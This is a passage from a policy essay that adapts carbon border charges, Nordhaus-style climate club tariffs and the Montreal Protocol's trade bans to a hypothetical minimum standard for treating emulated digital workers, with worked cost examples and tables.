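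Default values would carry over easily. If an exporter refused to disclose its records, the club could assume that it provided no protections and used 91 hours, 30% more than usual, and charge it 91 × $0.40 = $36.40. An exporter that proved it used only 70 hours, but admitted that it gave its emulations no rest, would pay $28. The mark-up would therefore give exporters a reason to report their hours accurately, but not to treat their emulations better.

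Counting the hours would be harder for products that a firm can copy. Producing each tonne of steel causes emissions, but a design program that took 7,000 emulation-hours to write takes none to copy. If the firm sells 10,000 copies, each accounts for 0.7 hours and incurs a charge of $0.28. The firm doesn't know at first how many copies it will sell. CBAM's yearly declarations would let it correct the figure as sales came in, but the club would need a rule for products that sell for decades.

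The club would also have to decide how to treat physical goods designed by emulations. A foreign manufacturer could use the $100 drawings to build a $10,000 machine and export the machine. The missing $28 is 0.28% of the machine's price, far below the 5% at which the EU starts to consider a product. A rule like the EU's would therefore cover goods that consist mostly of emulated work, but not the much larger number that contain a little of it.

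### An hour of work is not a unit of harm

A steelmaker can lower its carbon charge by emitting less, which is what the EU wants. The emulation formula counts hours, which measure how much work the emulations did but not how well they lived. An employer could therefore cut its charge from $28 to $24 by treating its emulations worse, driving them hard enough to finish the drawings in 60 hours.

The charge can therefore reflect the emulations' treatment only through the deduction, and copying the EU's rules for deductions would produce some odd results. Suppose a foreign government pays its employers the full $0.40 an hour to let emulations rest. The EU gives no deduction for a carbon price that a government has refunded, because the refund removes the factory's reason to pollute less. But the emulations have rested regardless of who paid. A club worried only about the emulations would charge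 nothing, while a club worried about leakage would still charge $28, because the subsidised drawings sell for $100.

A tax creates the opposite problem. The EU deducts a carbon tax paid abroad from its border charge, and a foreign government might hope for the same treatment if it taxed emulated work at $0.40 an hour. The tax would raise the price of the drawings to $128 and end the undercutting, but it would not give the emulations any rest. Deducting it would let other countries satisfy the club without protecting any emulations, while refusing to deduct it would remove CBAM's main attraction for foreign treasuries, which is that they can keep the money at home.

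Costs also vary by country. If a country with cheap electricity can provide all the rest that the floor requires for $0.20 an hour, the formula would still charge its exporters $14 a batch for spending too little. The club could avoid this by crediting protections at what they cost inside the club. Exporters in that country could then spend $14 on rest and avoid a $28 charge. This would give them a reason to protect their emulations, which they lack when protection costs exactly as much as the charge.

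### Adding up different kinds of mistreatment

CBAM can apply one charge to different gases because their warming effects can be measured and compared. Fertiliser plants release nitrous oxide as well as carbon dioxide, and the regulation converts the nitrous oxide into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. No similar measurement shows how many sleepless nights are as bad for an emulated worker as one deletion, or whether any number of them is as bad as being copied without consent.

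The formula avoids this question by adding up what employers save, but some of the worst things an employer could do save very little money. Suppose the club's $0.40 consists of $0.30 for rest, $0.09 for storage after the job ends and $0.01 for checking consent. An exporter whose willing workers never rest would owe $21 on a batch of drawings, while one that had copied people against their will, but let them rest and stored them afterwards, would owe $0.70.

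The club could instead weight each failing by how much it harms the emulation. This fits Saad's argument from externalities, in which the harm that matters is the harm to the digital mind. But someone would have to choose the weights, and countries would dispute them. The charge would also stop matching the competitive advantage the exporter gained. If the club valued the harm of an hour without rest at $5, it would charge $350 on drawings worth $100, which would amount to a ban.

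### Whether to charge for mistreatment at all

A border charge lets mistreatment continue for a fee. CBAM likewise lets pollution continue for a fee, but a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in one place can be offset by a tonne saved elsewhere, since the atmosphere ends up the same. An emulation that works without rest gains nothing when another emulation gets more rest. It doesn't receive the $28 either, which goes to the club's governments.

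Governments already make this distinction for human workers. The United States bans imports made with forced labour under a 1930 law, and it does not let importers pay a charge instead. A charge might suggest that forced labour is acceptable if the importer pays for it. It would also give the club revenue that depended on the abuse continuing.

One defence of the charge is that the club cannot forbid what happens in another country. It can only let the drawings in free, charge for them or keep them out, and letting them in free is hardly more respectful of the emulations. A charge also suits standards that are matters of degree. If an exporter gives three hours of rest when the floor is 3.2, banning its drawings would be out of proportion.

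These arguments apply to different parts of a floor. Copying people without consent and deliberately inflicting pain are grave wrongs that cost little to avoid, so a charge based on that cost would be tiny, and a ban would add little to honest exporters' costs. Rest and retirement are expensive to provide and come in degrees, which makes a charge more defensible. A club could therefore require proof of consent before admitting any emulated work and use the formula for the rest of the floor. The club would still be taking money for some real suffering, which anyone who thinks emulations have the same rights as people would find hard to accept.

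### Protecting only the hours that are exported

A steel company with one clean factory and one dirty one can practice resource shuffling, which means sending the clean steel to Europe and selling the dirty steel elsewhere to cut its charge without cutting its emissions. California faced this problem when it put a carbon price on electricity from other states, because a utility could replace a coal power contract with a gas power one while the coal power was sold to someone else. The state banned the practice but has had trouble enforcing the ban. Steel is easier to trace than electricity, but according to SteelOrbis' *EU strengthens CBAM with broader product coverage and stricter compliance rules*, the European steel industry association EUROFER welcomed member states' greater recognition of shuffling while warning that significant loopholes remained.

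Emulated work would be easy to shuffle. Suppose a country runs 1,000 emulation-hours and sells 200 of them to the club. Keeping the floor for all 1,000 hours would cost $400, but keeping it for only the 200 exported hours would cost $80 and still reduce the border charge to zero. The other 800 hours would go on as before.

This may still do some good if no emulation in the country had any protection before, because 200 hours of work now come with rest. But if some employers already provided rest for 200 hours of work, perhaps because their local customers cared, the country could send that work to the club and give the local customers unprotected work instead, leaving no emulation better off.

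Rest complicates the charge further because it is given to a worker, while the charge applies to a product. The 1,000 hours make up 125 eight-hour shifts, and the floor requires 3.2 hours of rest after each. If every emulation spent a fifth of each shift on work for the club, an employer could give each one 38 minutes of rest per shift and assign all of it to the exported work. The accounts would then show full compliance on 200 hours, even though no emulation had received the required 3.2 hours of rest after a shift.

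The usual reply is to charge by the country's average instead of each producer's own record. If the country protects only the 200 exported hours, its spending averages $0.08 an hour, so the club would charge $0.32 on each imported hour. The charge would then be the same whichever emulations worked for the club. The table compares the cost of protection plus the border charge under each method.

| What the country protects | Charge based on each producer | Charge based on the country's average |
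|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 + $80 = $80 | $0 + $80 = $80 |
| The 200 exported hours | $80 + $0 = $80 | $80 + $64 = $144 |
| All 1,000 hours | $400 + $0 = $400 | $400 + $0 = $400 |

Charging by the national average prevents shuffling, but it also makes partial protection unprofitable, since spending $80 on the exported hours saves only $16 at the border. A single employer has even less reason to improve, because its own spending barely moves the average and it pays much the same charge as the worst employer in the country. It can be sure of paying less only by selling less to the club. Carbon charges based on averages have the same fault, which is one reason to let a clean factory prove its own emissions. A charge based on the average mainly puts pressure on the government, which can raise the average level of protection by passing a law.

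The government would probably not pass such a law just to avoid the charge. Protecting all 1,000 hours costs $400 and saves at most $80 at the border. Better measurement cannot remove this limit, because it depends on the share of the country's emulated work that the club buys. The club would need a penalty larger than the cost of the floor on the work it imports, which it could create with a tariff on everything the country sells.

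Default values with a mark-up are a partial remedy for shuffling. The club could assess producers individually but apply a high default to any firm it suspected of shuffling, which would then lose the benefit of its protected hours. This would deter firms only if the club could see how they produced the work they sold elsewhere.

The club could instead base each company's charge on the average treatment of all its emulations. Suppose it charged $0.52 for an unprotected hour, 30% more than the cost of meeting the floor. A company that sold more than about 77% of its work to the club would then save money by protecting all its emulations, while one that sold less would save money by paying the charge. Companies could respond by splitting in two, with a protected subsidiary for the club and an unprotected one for other customers. A steelmaker might have to build another factory to do this, but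 an employer of emulations could copy its staff into the new subsidiary in an afternoon.

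## A tariff on everything non-members sell: the climate club

A charge matched to imports cannot induce a country that sells only a fifth of its emulated work to the club to adopt the floor, because the charge never exceeds the cost of the floor on that fifth. The climate club's tariff does not have this limit. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from countries outside the group. Members could reach that price with a tax, a market in allowances or both.

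The tariff does not depend on the carbon in each product because Nordhaus wants it to make governments join the club. A country's power stations warm the planet even if they serve only local customers, and a charge on the carbon in traded goods would barely affect those stations' emissions.

### Why agreements without penalties stay small

Let γ be the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and let θ be the share of it that falls on a particular country. A government that cares only about its own people will price carbon at

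τ = θγ

If the world consisted of ten equal countries, each would price carbon at a tenth of the damage it does worldwide (γ). Nordhaus shows that for countries of different sizes, the average price is γ multiplied by the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy. For actual national economies, that is about 12% of γ.

Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. If two countries agree to count the damage they do to each other, both raise their carbon price and gain. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose alone, so a member saves more money by quitting, and it still benefits from the other members' cuts. In Nordhaus's simplest model, where all countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. Dutta and Mateen (2025) also find a limit of three when countries cannot pay one another to take part.

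An emulation treaty would start from an even lower base, since θ is zero for a country that is indifferent to emulations.

### How large a tariff Nordhaus's club needs

Nordhaus estimated the necessary tariff with C-DICE, a model of 15 countries and regions that uses data from 2011. Each region's welfare is its output minus the cost of cutting emissions and climate damage, adjusted for the effects of tariffs. A region either joins and adopts the target carbon price or stays out and keeps the carbon price that is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no region would gain by switching sides, alone or together with others. The program searches for a stable coalition by picking regions at random, letting them switch if that benefits them, and repeating until no group would benefit from switching.

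In one example, the United States decides whether to join when the other rich countries are already members and the target carbon price is $25. Without a tariff, it stays out, because joining would raise its spending on emission cuts by $11.6 billion a year and spare it $3.4 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion. With a 4% tariff on non-members, it joins. Staying out would now cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would earn it $36.7 billion because it could levy the tariff on the remaining outsiders. That income would disappear if every country joined, but the $15.6 billion penalty alone is larger than the $8.2 billion net loss from joining.

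In this example, the country's own benefits offset 29% of the extra cost of joining, and the tariff has to outweigh the rest. If a country were indifferent to the welfare of emulated workers, the tariff would have to outweigh the entire extra cost of adopting a welfare floor.

Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When he started the model from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits without trade penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. Tariffs of 2% or 3% were enough to bring in every region when the target carbon price was $12.50 or $25. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains.

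With a target carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside the club. With mid-sized tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower than under a $50 target, because most countries chose to pay the tariff rather than join. The tariff hurts an outsider equally whatever the target, but the cost of joining rises steeply with the target. A large country that would choose a tenth of the target on its own has to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to meet a $25 target, but from $10 to $100 to meet a $100 target, and the last tonnes of emissions are the most expensive to cut. A club for emulations could make the same mistake by requiring so much rest in its minimum standards that members left.

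Nordhaus also defends the tariff as a rough charge for the harm non-members cause. If the United States stays out of a club with a $25 carbon price target, its extra emissions do about $16 billion of damage a year to other countries, and a 2% tariff costs it about $10 billion. A club for emulations could not compare its tariff with the harm, because nobody has put a dollar value on making an emulation work an hour without rest. It would have to set the rate based on what would make governments join.

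*Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus 2021) later extended the analysis to many periods. It found that tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology could together support deep emission cuts. Neither could do so alone, because the cuts would cost too much without the technology and countries would still free-ride without the tariffs.

Cheaper computers would not help a welfare floor in the same way. If the floor in the running example consists only of rest, it requires 3.2 hours of rest for every eight hours of work, which adds 40% to the cost of an emulation-hour whether the hour costs a dollar or a cent. The club would need technology that makes protection cheaper relative to work, such as a way for emulations to recover in one hour instead of three.

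### Why a threat does more than a matched charge

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared carbon border taxes with a climate club using a model of 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. They worked out the best version of each policy, so that neither would fail through poor design.

If every government adopts the carbon tax that suits its own people, world emissions fall by 5.4%. Optimal border taxes cut the remaining emissions by another 1.3%. A worldwide carbon tax equal to the full damage would cut those remaining emissions by 37.6%, so the border taxes achieve only 3.4% of that reduction. A climate club cuts emissions much more than border taxes do, especially if its founders are powerful.

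| Founders | Highest carbon price at which every country joins | Cut in world emissions | Share of the cut from an ideal worldwide tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The 3.4% and the 33–68% have different starting points. The club's figure includes every cut since 2014, while the border taxes' figure excludes the 5.4% cut that governments would make out of self-interest. With that cut included, domestic and border taxes together reduce emissions by 6.6%, which is 16% of the ideal 41.0%. Even the club founded by the EU alone achieves twice that share.

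Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give three reasons why border taxes reduce emissions so little. First, the taxes in their model use national averages for each industry, so a firm gains nothing by polluting less. (The EU's mechanism partly avoids this by letting factories prove their own emissions.) Second, industries that trade little produce more than 80% of the emissions from production, and a border tax does not reach what they sell at home. Third, lower demand for fuel makes it cheaper, so countries without a carbon tax burn more of it.

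The club's tariff pressures governments to join. A government that joins has to tax the emissions of all its firms, including those that never export. If the threat of the tariff persuades every country to join, nobody pays it, and no untaxed market remains for cheap fuel.

Emulated work could escape a border charge in similar ways. Emulations that serve local customers are like the industries that trade little. Hardware could have the same role as fuel. If the club bought fewer drawings, computers in the lax jurisdiction would stand idle, their rent would fall, and other customers could hire more unprotected emulations.

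### What would make a holdout join

Suppose a country outside the club does not care about emulations. It will adopt the floor only if the tariff costs it more than the floor would. Let t be the tariff rate, s the share of the country's output that it sells to the club, and c the cost of the floor as a share of output. The country joins when

t × s > c

This assumes that exporters absorb the whole tariff and that the country would lose no customers elsewhere by adopting the floor. Both assumptions make joining the club look more attractive.

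In the running example, the floor costs $28 on $100 of output, so c is 28%. The tariff must reach 140% if the country sells 20% of its output to the club, or about 47% if it sells 60%. These rates are far above Nordhaus's because the floor costs far more than a carbon price. A $25 carbon price would have cost the United States less than 0.1% of its output in 2011, whereas the floor costs 28% of the output of an industry that might dominate the economy.

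The main advantage of taxing everything a country sells, instead of only its emulated work, is that countries with other exports are easier to persuade. Suppose that for every $100 of emulated output, a country sells the club $20 of drawings and $180 of fruit and furniture. A 14% tariff on the $200 then costs it $28.

Exporters would stop selling to the club rather than pay the 140% tariff, which comes to $140 on $100 of drawings. The most the country can lose from any tariff is therefore its gains from that trade, meaning what it earned from selling to the club beyond what the same resources could earn elsewhere. If each $100 of sales to the club leaves the country $25 better off, a country that sells 60% of its output there can lose at most $15 per $100 of output, so even a higher tariff would not persuade it to spend $28 to avoid that loss.

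*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) finds the same limit in a model of actual economies. The best club has a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods. It includes every country except Russia, other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. The main holdouts export oil and gas and are otherwise relatively closed to trade, so they would lose much more from a carbon tax than from a tariff. They would join only if the tax were very small. Some poorer countries in Asia and Africa would also refuse a high tax whatever the tariff, so the best tax is $110 rather than the $130 that would be best if no country could opt out.

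Bourany also considers replacing the 50% tariff with a charge on the carbon in imports. The charge would have to be $1,250 a tonne, more than eleven times the tax inside the club, because most goods contain little carbon relative to their price. At the ordinary carbon price, the charge would be much less effective at making countries join.

The gains from trade in emulated work might be especially small. Hanson expects competition between copies to bring the price of that work down almost to cost, which would leave exporters almost no margin to absorb a tariff. With a tariff above 28%, the club's customers would buy drawings from its own members for $128. The exporters would lose those customers but could rent their hardware to someone else.

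This would also weaken the members' motive to enforce the tariff. In Nordhaus's model, members profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers. Sellers of emulated work could not lower theirs, so the members' own customers would bear the cost, and each government would be tempted to let the cheap drawings in.

### One rule for every employer in a country

A country-wide tariff prevents resource shuffling because it does not depend on which emulations did the work sold to the club. Suppose a country runs 1,000 emulation-hours and sells the output of 600 to the club for $857. The table compares the country's costs under a matched charge and under a 50% tariff that exporters absorb. Each entry is the cost of protecting emulations plus the amount paid at the border.

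| What the country protects | Matched charge | 50% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 + $240 = $240 | $0 + $429 = $429 |
| The 600 exported hours | $240 + $0 = $240 | $240 + $429 = $669 |
| All 1,000 hours | $400 + $0 = $400 | $400 + $0 = $400 |

The matched charge gives the country no reason to protect the 400 hours that serve other customers. The tariff does, because it makes protecting everyone the cheapest choice and protecting only the exported hours the most expensive.

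The tariff is harsh on good employers in bad jurisdictions. Suppose a firm gives its emulations everything the floor requires, although its government does not demand it. Its drawings cost $128 to produce, and the tariff raises their price in the club to $192. A competitor that gives its emulations no rest can sell there for $150. The better employer also pays more tariff, $64 against $50, because the tariff is a percentage of the price.

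That firm could avoid the tariff by copying its staff to a member country, and its emulations would be no worse off. But the lax jurisdiction would lose one of the employers most likely to support a floor. If the club instead exempted firms that proved they treat their emulations well, companies could split in two, as they could under a matched charge.

### Asking less of outsiders

Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes that a small group of countries set a high carbon price for themselves and demand a lower one from everyone else. The other countries form a second tier, which must price carbon at a fixed fraction (the match rate) of the first tier's average price or face tariffs.

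The founders choose the highest match rate they can get without starting a trade war. Iverson assumes that this maximum is proportional to the founders' share of the world economy, and acknowledges that the rule is ad hoc. With the United States and the EU as founders, the match rate is 43% and world emission cuts reach 32% of the efficient level. Cuts would reach 9% if the same two formed an ordinary club that nobody else joined, and 7% with no club at all.

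Outsiders' cuts account for only part of the improvement. The founders also raise their own carbon price, because each increase now makes every other country raise its price too. Iverson compares this to donation matching, which gives people a reason to donate more.

A welfare floor could also have two levels. If outsiders had to spend 43% of what the founders spend, their floor would cost about $0.17 an hour, or $12 per batch of drawings. Alternatively, the lower level could leave out rest, which accounts for $0.30 of the $0.40 an hour in the earlier breakdown, and require only consent checks and storage, which cost $0.10 an hour, or $7 per batch. The table gives the tariff needed for each floor, again assuming that exporters absorb it and sell nothing else to the club.

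| Share of output sold to the club | Full floor ($28) | 43% of the floor ($12) | Consent and storage ($7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140% | 60% | 35% |
| 40% | 70% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| 80% | 35% | 15% | 9% |

Consent and storage look like the best terms to demand first. They cost a quarter as much as the full floor and would prohibit two of the worst things an employer can do, copying people against their will and deleting them. But they would not guarantee workers any rest, and firms in the founding countries, whose drawings cost $128, would still have to compete with imports that cost $107. The founders could add a border charge for the missing $21, using the tariff to secure the minimum and the matched charge to cover the rest of the floor.

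Iverson's matching effect would be weaker for emulations. If the founders raised their own floor, outsiders would have to raise theirs by 43% as much, which would please voters who care about emulations in every country. But the gap between the founders' costs and outsiders' costs would also grow, so more firms would ask for a lower floor.

### Retaliation

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and proposes amending trade law to forbid it. Speaking at a 2015 discussion of the plan, Zeckhauser objected that "not so nice" countries could easily retaliate and that tariffs tend to get out of hand (The Harvard Crimson, 2015).

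The club survives retaliation in some models. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let outsiders retaliate with the tariffs that suit them best, and every country still joins at the carbon prices in their results. Bourany finds that retaliation makes leaving more attractive when the carbon tax is high and the club's tariff is moderate, but that a large enough club can threaten a trade war so costly that every country joins. Iverson is more worried about small clubs, which have little trade to withhold, and cites research suggesting that the United States may be "too big to punish".

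In actual trade disputes, some governments have retaliated and others have backed down. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on exports of rare-earth metals. Both countries cut their tariffs sharply the next month. The EU prepared retaliatory tariffs that year, but suspended them and accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports.

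Those tariffs had nothing to do with a club, and governments might resent a penalty less if they could escape it by meeting a published standard. But the contrast between China and the EU suggests that a country can resist if it sells something its opponent cannot easily replace. A lax jurisdiction that did most of the club's engineering or accounting would be in that position. It could threaten to stop work, which might hurt the club more than losing the club's business would hurt the jurisdiction.

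### Who founds the club, and whether they stay united

A club is strongest when its founders buy a lot from the countries they want to persuade. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulation with the EU and the United States as founders, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. China joins much later. India and Australia join last, when staying out would mean facing tariffs from almost every other country.

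The early stage is the hardest because a new club has few members and weak tariffs. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards work best while few countries cooperate and that penalties become useful later. A young club might have to start by paying countries to join.

The founders also have to hold one another to the agreement. In Iverson's model, world emission cuts fall from 32% of the efficient level to 16% if the founders penalise outsiders but not each other. An emulation club could have the same weakness if its largest member stopped enforcing the floor at home and the others were afraid to put a tariff on that member's goods.

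### A lax economy that outgrows the club

A small country that rents out hardware and sells nearly everything to the club would be easy to threaten. If it sells 90% of its output there, a tariff of about 31% costs it as much as the floor would, provided its exporters can absorb the tariff. But if the country adopted the floor, employers could move their emulated workers to another small country the same day, and the club would have to start again. The club would need to apply its tariff automatically to any country without a floor, so that employers gained nothing in its market by moving.

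A large lax economy would be harder to influence, particularly if it grew as fast as Hanson thinks an emulation economy might. Suppose it sells 60% of its output to the club, and its output then doubles twice while the club's purchases stay the same. The club's share falls to 15%, and the tariff needed rises from 47% to 187%. If output doubled every month, this would take two months, much less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

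The club's share would fall more slowly if its members had fast-growing emulation economies and bought more as they grew. A club is therefore more likely to succeed if it forms before emulated work becomes a large industry, and if its members allow emulations subject to a minimum standard of treatment instead of banning them. Countries that banned emulations would avoid taking part in any mistreatment, but they might soon have too little trade to influence non-members.

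### Why no such climate club exists

Nordhaus calls the club an idealised solution that "will never exist in its pure form", and no group of countries has put a uniform tariff on outsiders for failing to price carbon. In a bachelor's thesis reviewing the literature, *The Climate Club Approach*, Melin (2020) found that such clubs existed only as proposals and faced legal and political barriers. The evidence that they would work comes from models in which governments calculate and act on their national interest.

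The founders would have to agree on a carbon price, and the United States has never had a national one. They would also have to break or rewrite trade rules they spent decades negotiating. Nordhaus thinks countries should accept the danger to the trading system only if the climate benefits are clear, and warns against using the method "for every worthy initiative". Advocates of an emulation club would have to persuade governments that the treatment of emulations is as serious as climate change, although most of the harm would fall on beings who might have no vote.

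The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, established an organisation called the Climate Club in 2022 and launched it fully at the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023. It is a forum in which more than 40 members cooperate on cleaner heavy industry. They compare policies, work towards common ways of measuring the emissions from products such as steel, and help poorer countries find finance and technology. Members do not have to adopt a common carbon price, and countries that stay out pay no tariff. A similar forum for emulations could agree on definitions of an hour of rest and valid consent, which any of the trade instruments would need, but it would give an indifferent government no reason to require rest or consent.

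## A ban on trade with non-parties: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol comes closer to Nordhaus's club than any climate treaty has, because it backs its limits on ozone-destroying chemicals by banning trade in those chemicals with non-parties. It became the first environmental treaty that every country had joined when East Timor ratified it in 2009 (de Anzizu, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, 2023). The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow foam and clean circuit boards, and halons, which put out fires.

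### What members may not trade

*Article 4*, the current text of the rules on non-parties from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), begins with trade in the chemicals themselves. Members had to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-parties in January 1990 and exporting to them by January 1993. Later amendments added bans on more chemicals. A country that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

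Article 4 also covers products that contain the chemicals. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (OECD, 1997) lists the six categories members agreed on: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and heat pumps, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards, and some ingredients of foam. The list took effect in May 1992, and members then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties.

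Products made with the chemicals but not containing them caused more disagreement. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the article for the United States, recalls in an oral history published by ADST that he wanted restrictions on these too, mainly because electronics makers washed their chips in CFCs. The American and Finnish negotiators met with many other Europeans and settled on a promise to study whether a ban was feasible.

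The rules on technology are looser. Members must discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals "to the fullest practicable extent", and must not offer new subsidies, aid or insurance for these exports. Equipment that recycles or destroys the chemicals is exempt.

A non-party is exempt from the bans on chemicals and products if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and it has submitted data to show this. Reinstein says only Colombia ever used this exemption. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) describes how a small standing committee checked the data that non-parties submitted.

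### Products made with CFCs

The closest precedent for the $100 drawings in the running example is a circuit board washed in CFCs. The board was made using CFCs but does not contain them, just as the drawings do not contain the emulations that made them. The treaty's panel of technical and economic experts studied such products in 1993. A laboratory could find traces of the chemicals in some of them, at great expense, but would find nothing in others, including electronics. Because the range of products was huge and each had used very little of the chemicals, the panel concluded that detection would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified.

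The members accepted this advice at their meeting in Bangkok. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they recorded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the question at regular intervals, but nobody has revived the idea.

The panel's concern about detection would apply even more strongly to emulated work, because no test of a drawing can show whether the emulated worker who made it had slept. But the amounts at stake would not be small. Emulated work accounts for $70 of the drawings' $100 cost, so a club would have much more reason to pay for enforcement than the ozone treaty's members did.

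The club could also avoid testing products by refusing all drawings from a country without a floor. That would shut out that country's human engineers too, and would require the club to know where a drawing came from.

### How a ban can tip countries into joining

A ban hurts an outsider more as more countries join, because the outsider has fewer customers and suppliers left. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an article on the economist Scott Barrett's views, describes a tipping point after which the shrinking market all but forced the remaining countries to join.

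A simple model shows where the tipping point lies. Suppose that identical countries sell emulated work to one another and care nothing about how emulations are treated. Let g be what a country gains from being able to sell to all the others, c what the floor costs it, and x the share of the world market that has joined. A member can sell only to members, so it gets xg − c. An outsider can sell only to outsiders, so it gets (1 − x)g. Joining pays when

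x > ½ + c/(2g)

Every country prefers to stay out below this share and to join above it. Suppose g is $25 for each $100 of drawings. The table also includes a fund that, like the ozone treaty's, pays some of a joining country's costs.

| What a country must adopt | Cost to the country | Share that must already have joined |
|---|---|---|
| Full floor | $28 | None is large enough |
| Full floor, with a fund paying half | $14 | 78% |
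| Consent checks and storage only | $7 | 64% |
| Full floor, with a fund paying everything | $0 | 50% |

The founders need a reason other than the trade ban to reach the tipping point, such as concern for emulations. The Montreal Protocol covered well over half of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances from the start, because it could not take effect until at least eleven countries with two-thirds of that consumption had ratified it. Reinstein estimates that industrialised countries accounted for 90% of consumption and almost all production.

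The threat to stop trading also has to be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable because members that gave up CFCs did not want production to move to countries that had not. Reinstein gives the example of refrigerators, where CFC substitutes were more expensive and slightly less efficient, so a foreign manufacturer that kept using CFCs could have taken over the American market.

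Both men say that members never had to impose the restrictions. The bans on the chemicals were legally in force from 1990, so the men presumably mean that no important country stayed out for long.

An emulation club would have less support for its threat because its own customers would bear the cost. Barrett also warns that harsher punishments are usually less believable.

### What else brought countries in

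The treaty included the ban from the start, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until 1990, when members meeting in London agreed to cover their extra cost of complying through a new Multilateral Fund. India and China had made clear that they would not join without adequate money. The Fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for those two countries. By 2009 contributions had passed $2.5 billion, according to Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009). Barrett argues that the payments fully compensated developing countries for joining and that the ban penalized those that stayed out.

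South Korea is the best evidence that the ban itself worked. It was on the way to making all the CFCs it needed, as domestic production rose from 36% of consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. The cost of switching looked much higher than anything the Fund would pay. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, largely to countries that might ban those products, and it joined in 1992. Reinstein says the negotiators had meant the restrictions as a message to countries like Korea.

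The members gave up on banning such electronics in 1993, a year after Korea joined. The threat may therefore have worked because nobody yet knew that it was impractical. An emulation club could not count on that, since governments would already have read that emulated work is hard to trace.

Korea had other reasons to join. Developing countries that joined got an extra ten years to phase out the chemicals and could keep buying them in the meantime, whereas outsiders would lose their supplies at once. Substitutes were also becoming available. DuPont, the main American producer, said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. Barrett points out that the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty created a new market for them as it phased out CFCs.

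The problem looked harder than this at the time. DeSombre stresses in an article that the ozone negotiations began with uncertainty about both the damage and the cost of preventing it. American industries insisted that they had no affordable alternatives.

Duncan Brack's report on the treaty's trade rules concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members, and also credits them with limiting ozone depletion. The negotiators later disagreed about whether they had written the rules mainly to attract members or to stop factories from moving. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effect of the ban from that of the money offered to developing countries. Most developing countries waited for the money before joining, but Korea joined even though the money looked insufficient.

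### Evidence from trade agreements

The statistics are better for the amendments that added new chemicals. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) examines how quickly countries ratified four of them. Developed countries took an average of 4.4 years to ratify the 1990 amendment, and developing countries took 7.8. Until a country ratified an amendment, it was a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added.

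The study relates a country's chance of ratifying in a given year to the number of trade agreements it belonged to and the number of clauses in those agreements about ozone-depleting chemicals. Some clauses require compliance with the Protocol, and others require controls on the chemicals. Each figure below is a range from two statistical models, one of which accounts for all fixed differences between countries and for anything that affected every country in a given year.

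| Amendment | Increase in chance of ratifying, per trade agreement | Further increase, per ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These results fit the idea that countries with more trade to lose join sooner. They do not show whether the ban brought countries into the original treaty, which most had joined before the first clauses appeared in 1994. A government that was opening its economy may also have been becoming more willing to join treaties in general, and neither model rules that out.

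The clauses also seem to have affected behaviour. Lundberg and colleagues compared countries' CFC use in the three years before and the three years after they signed trade agreements, looking at 265 agreements in all. CFC use fell after countries signed agreements with ozone clauses. It rose after they signed agreements without such clauses, although on average they stayed within their limits. Whether a country could enforce the clause through the agreement's own dispute procedure made no clear difference to CFC use.

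*Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that half of the 44 agreements with ozone clauses were between one developed country and one or more developing countries. An emulation club could likewise ask poorer countries to accept a welfare floor in return for better access to the club's market, which might cause less resentment than a ban.

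### Paying countries to protect emulations

A fund for emulations would have to keep paying indefinitely, whereas a factory that has switched from CFCs needs little further help. Rest costs $0.40 for every hour that an emulation works, and employers could raise the total by making more emulations.

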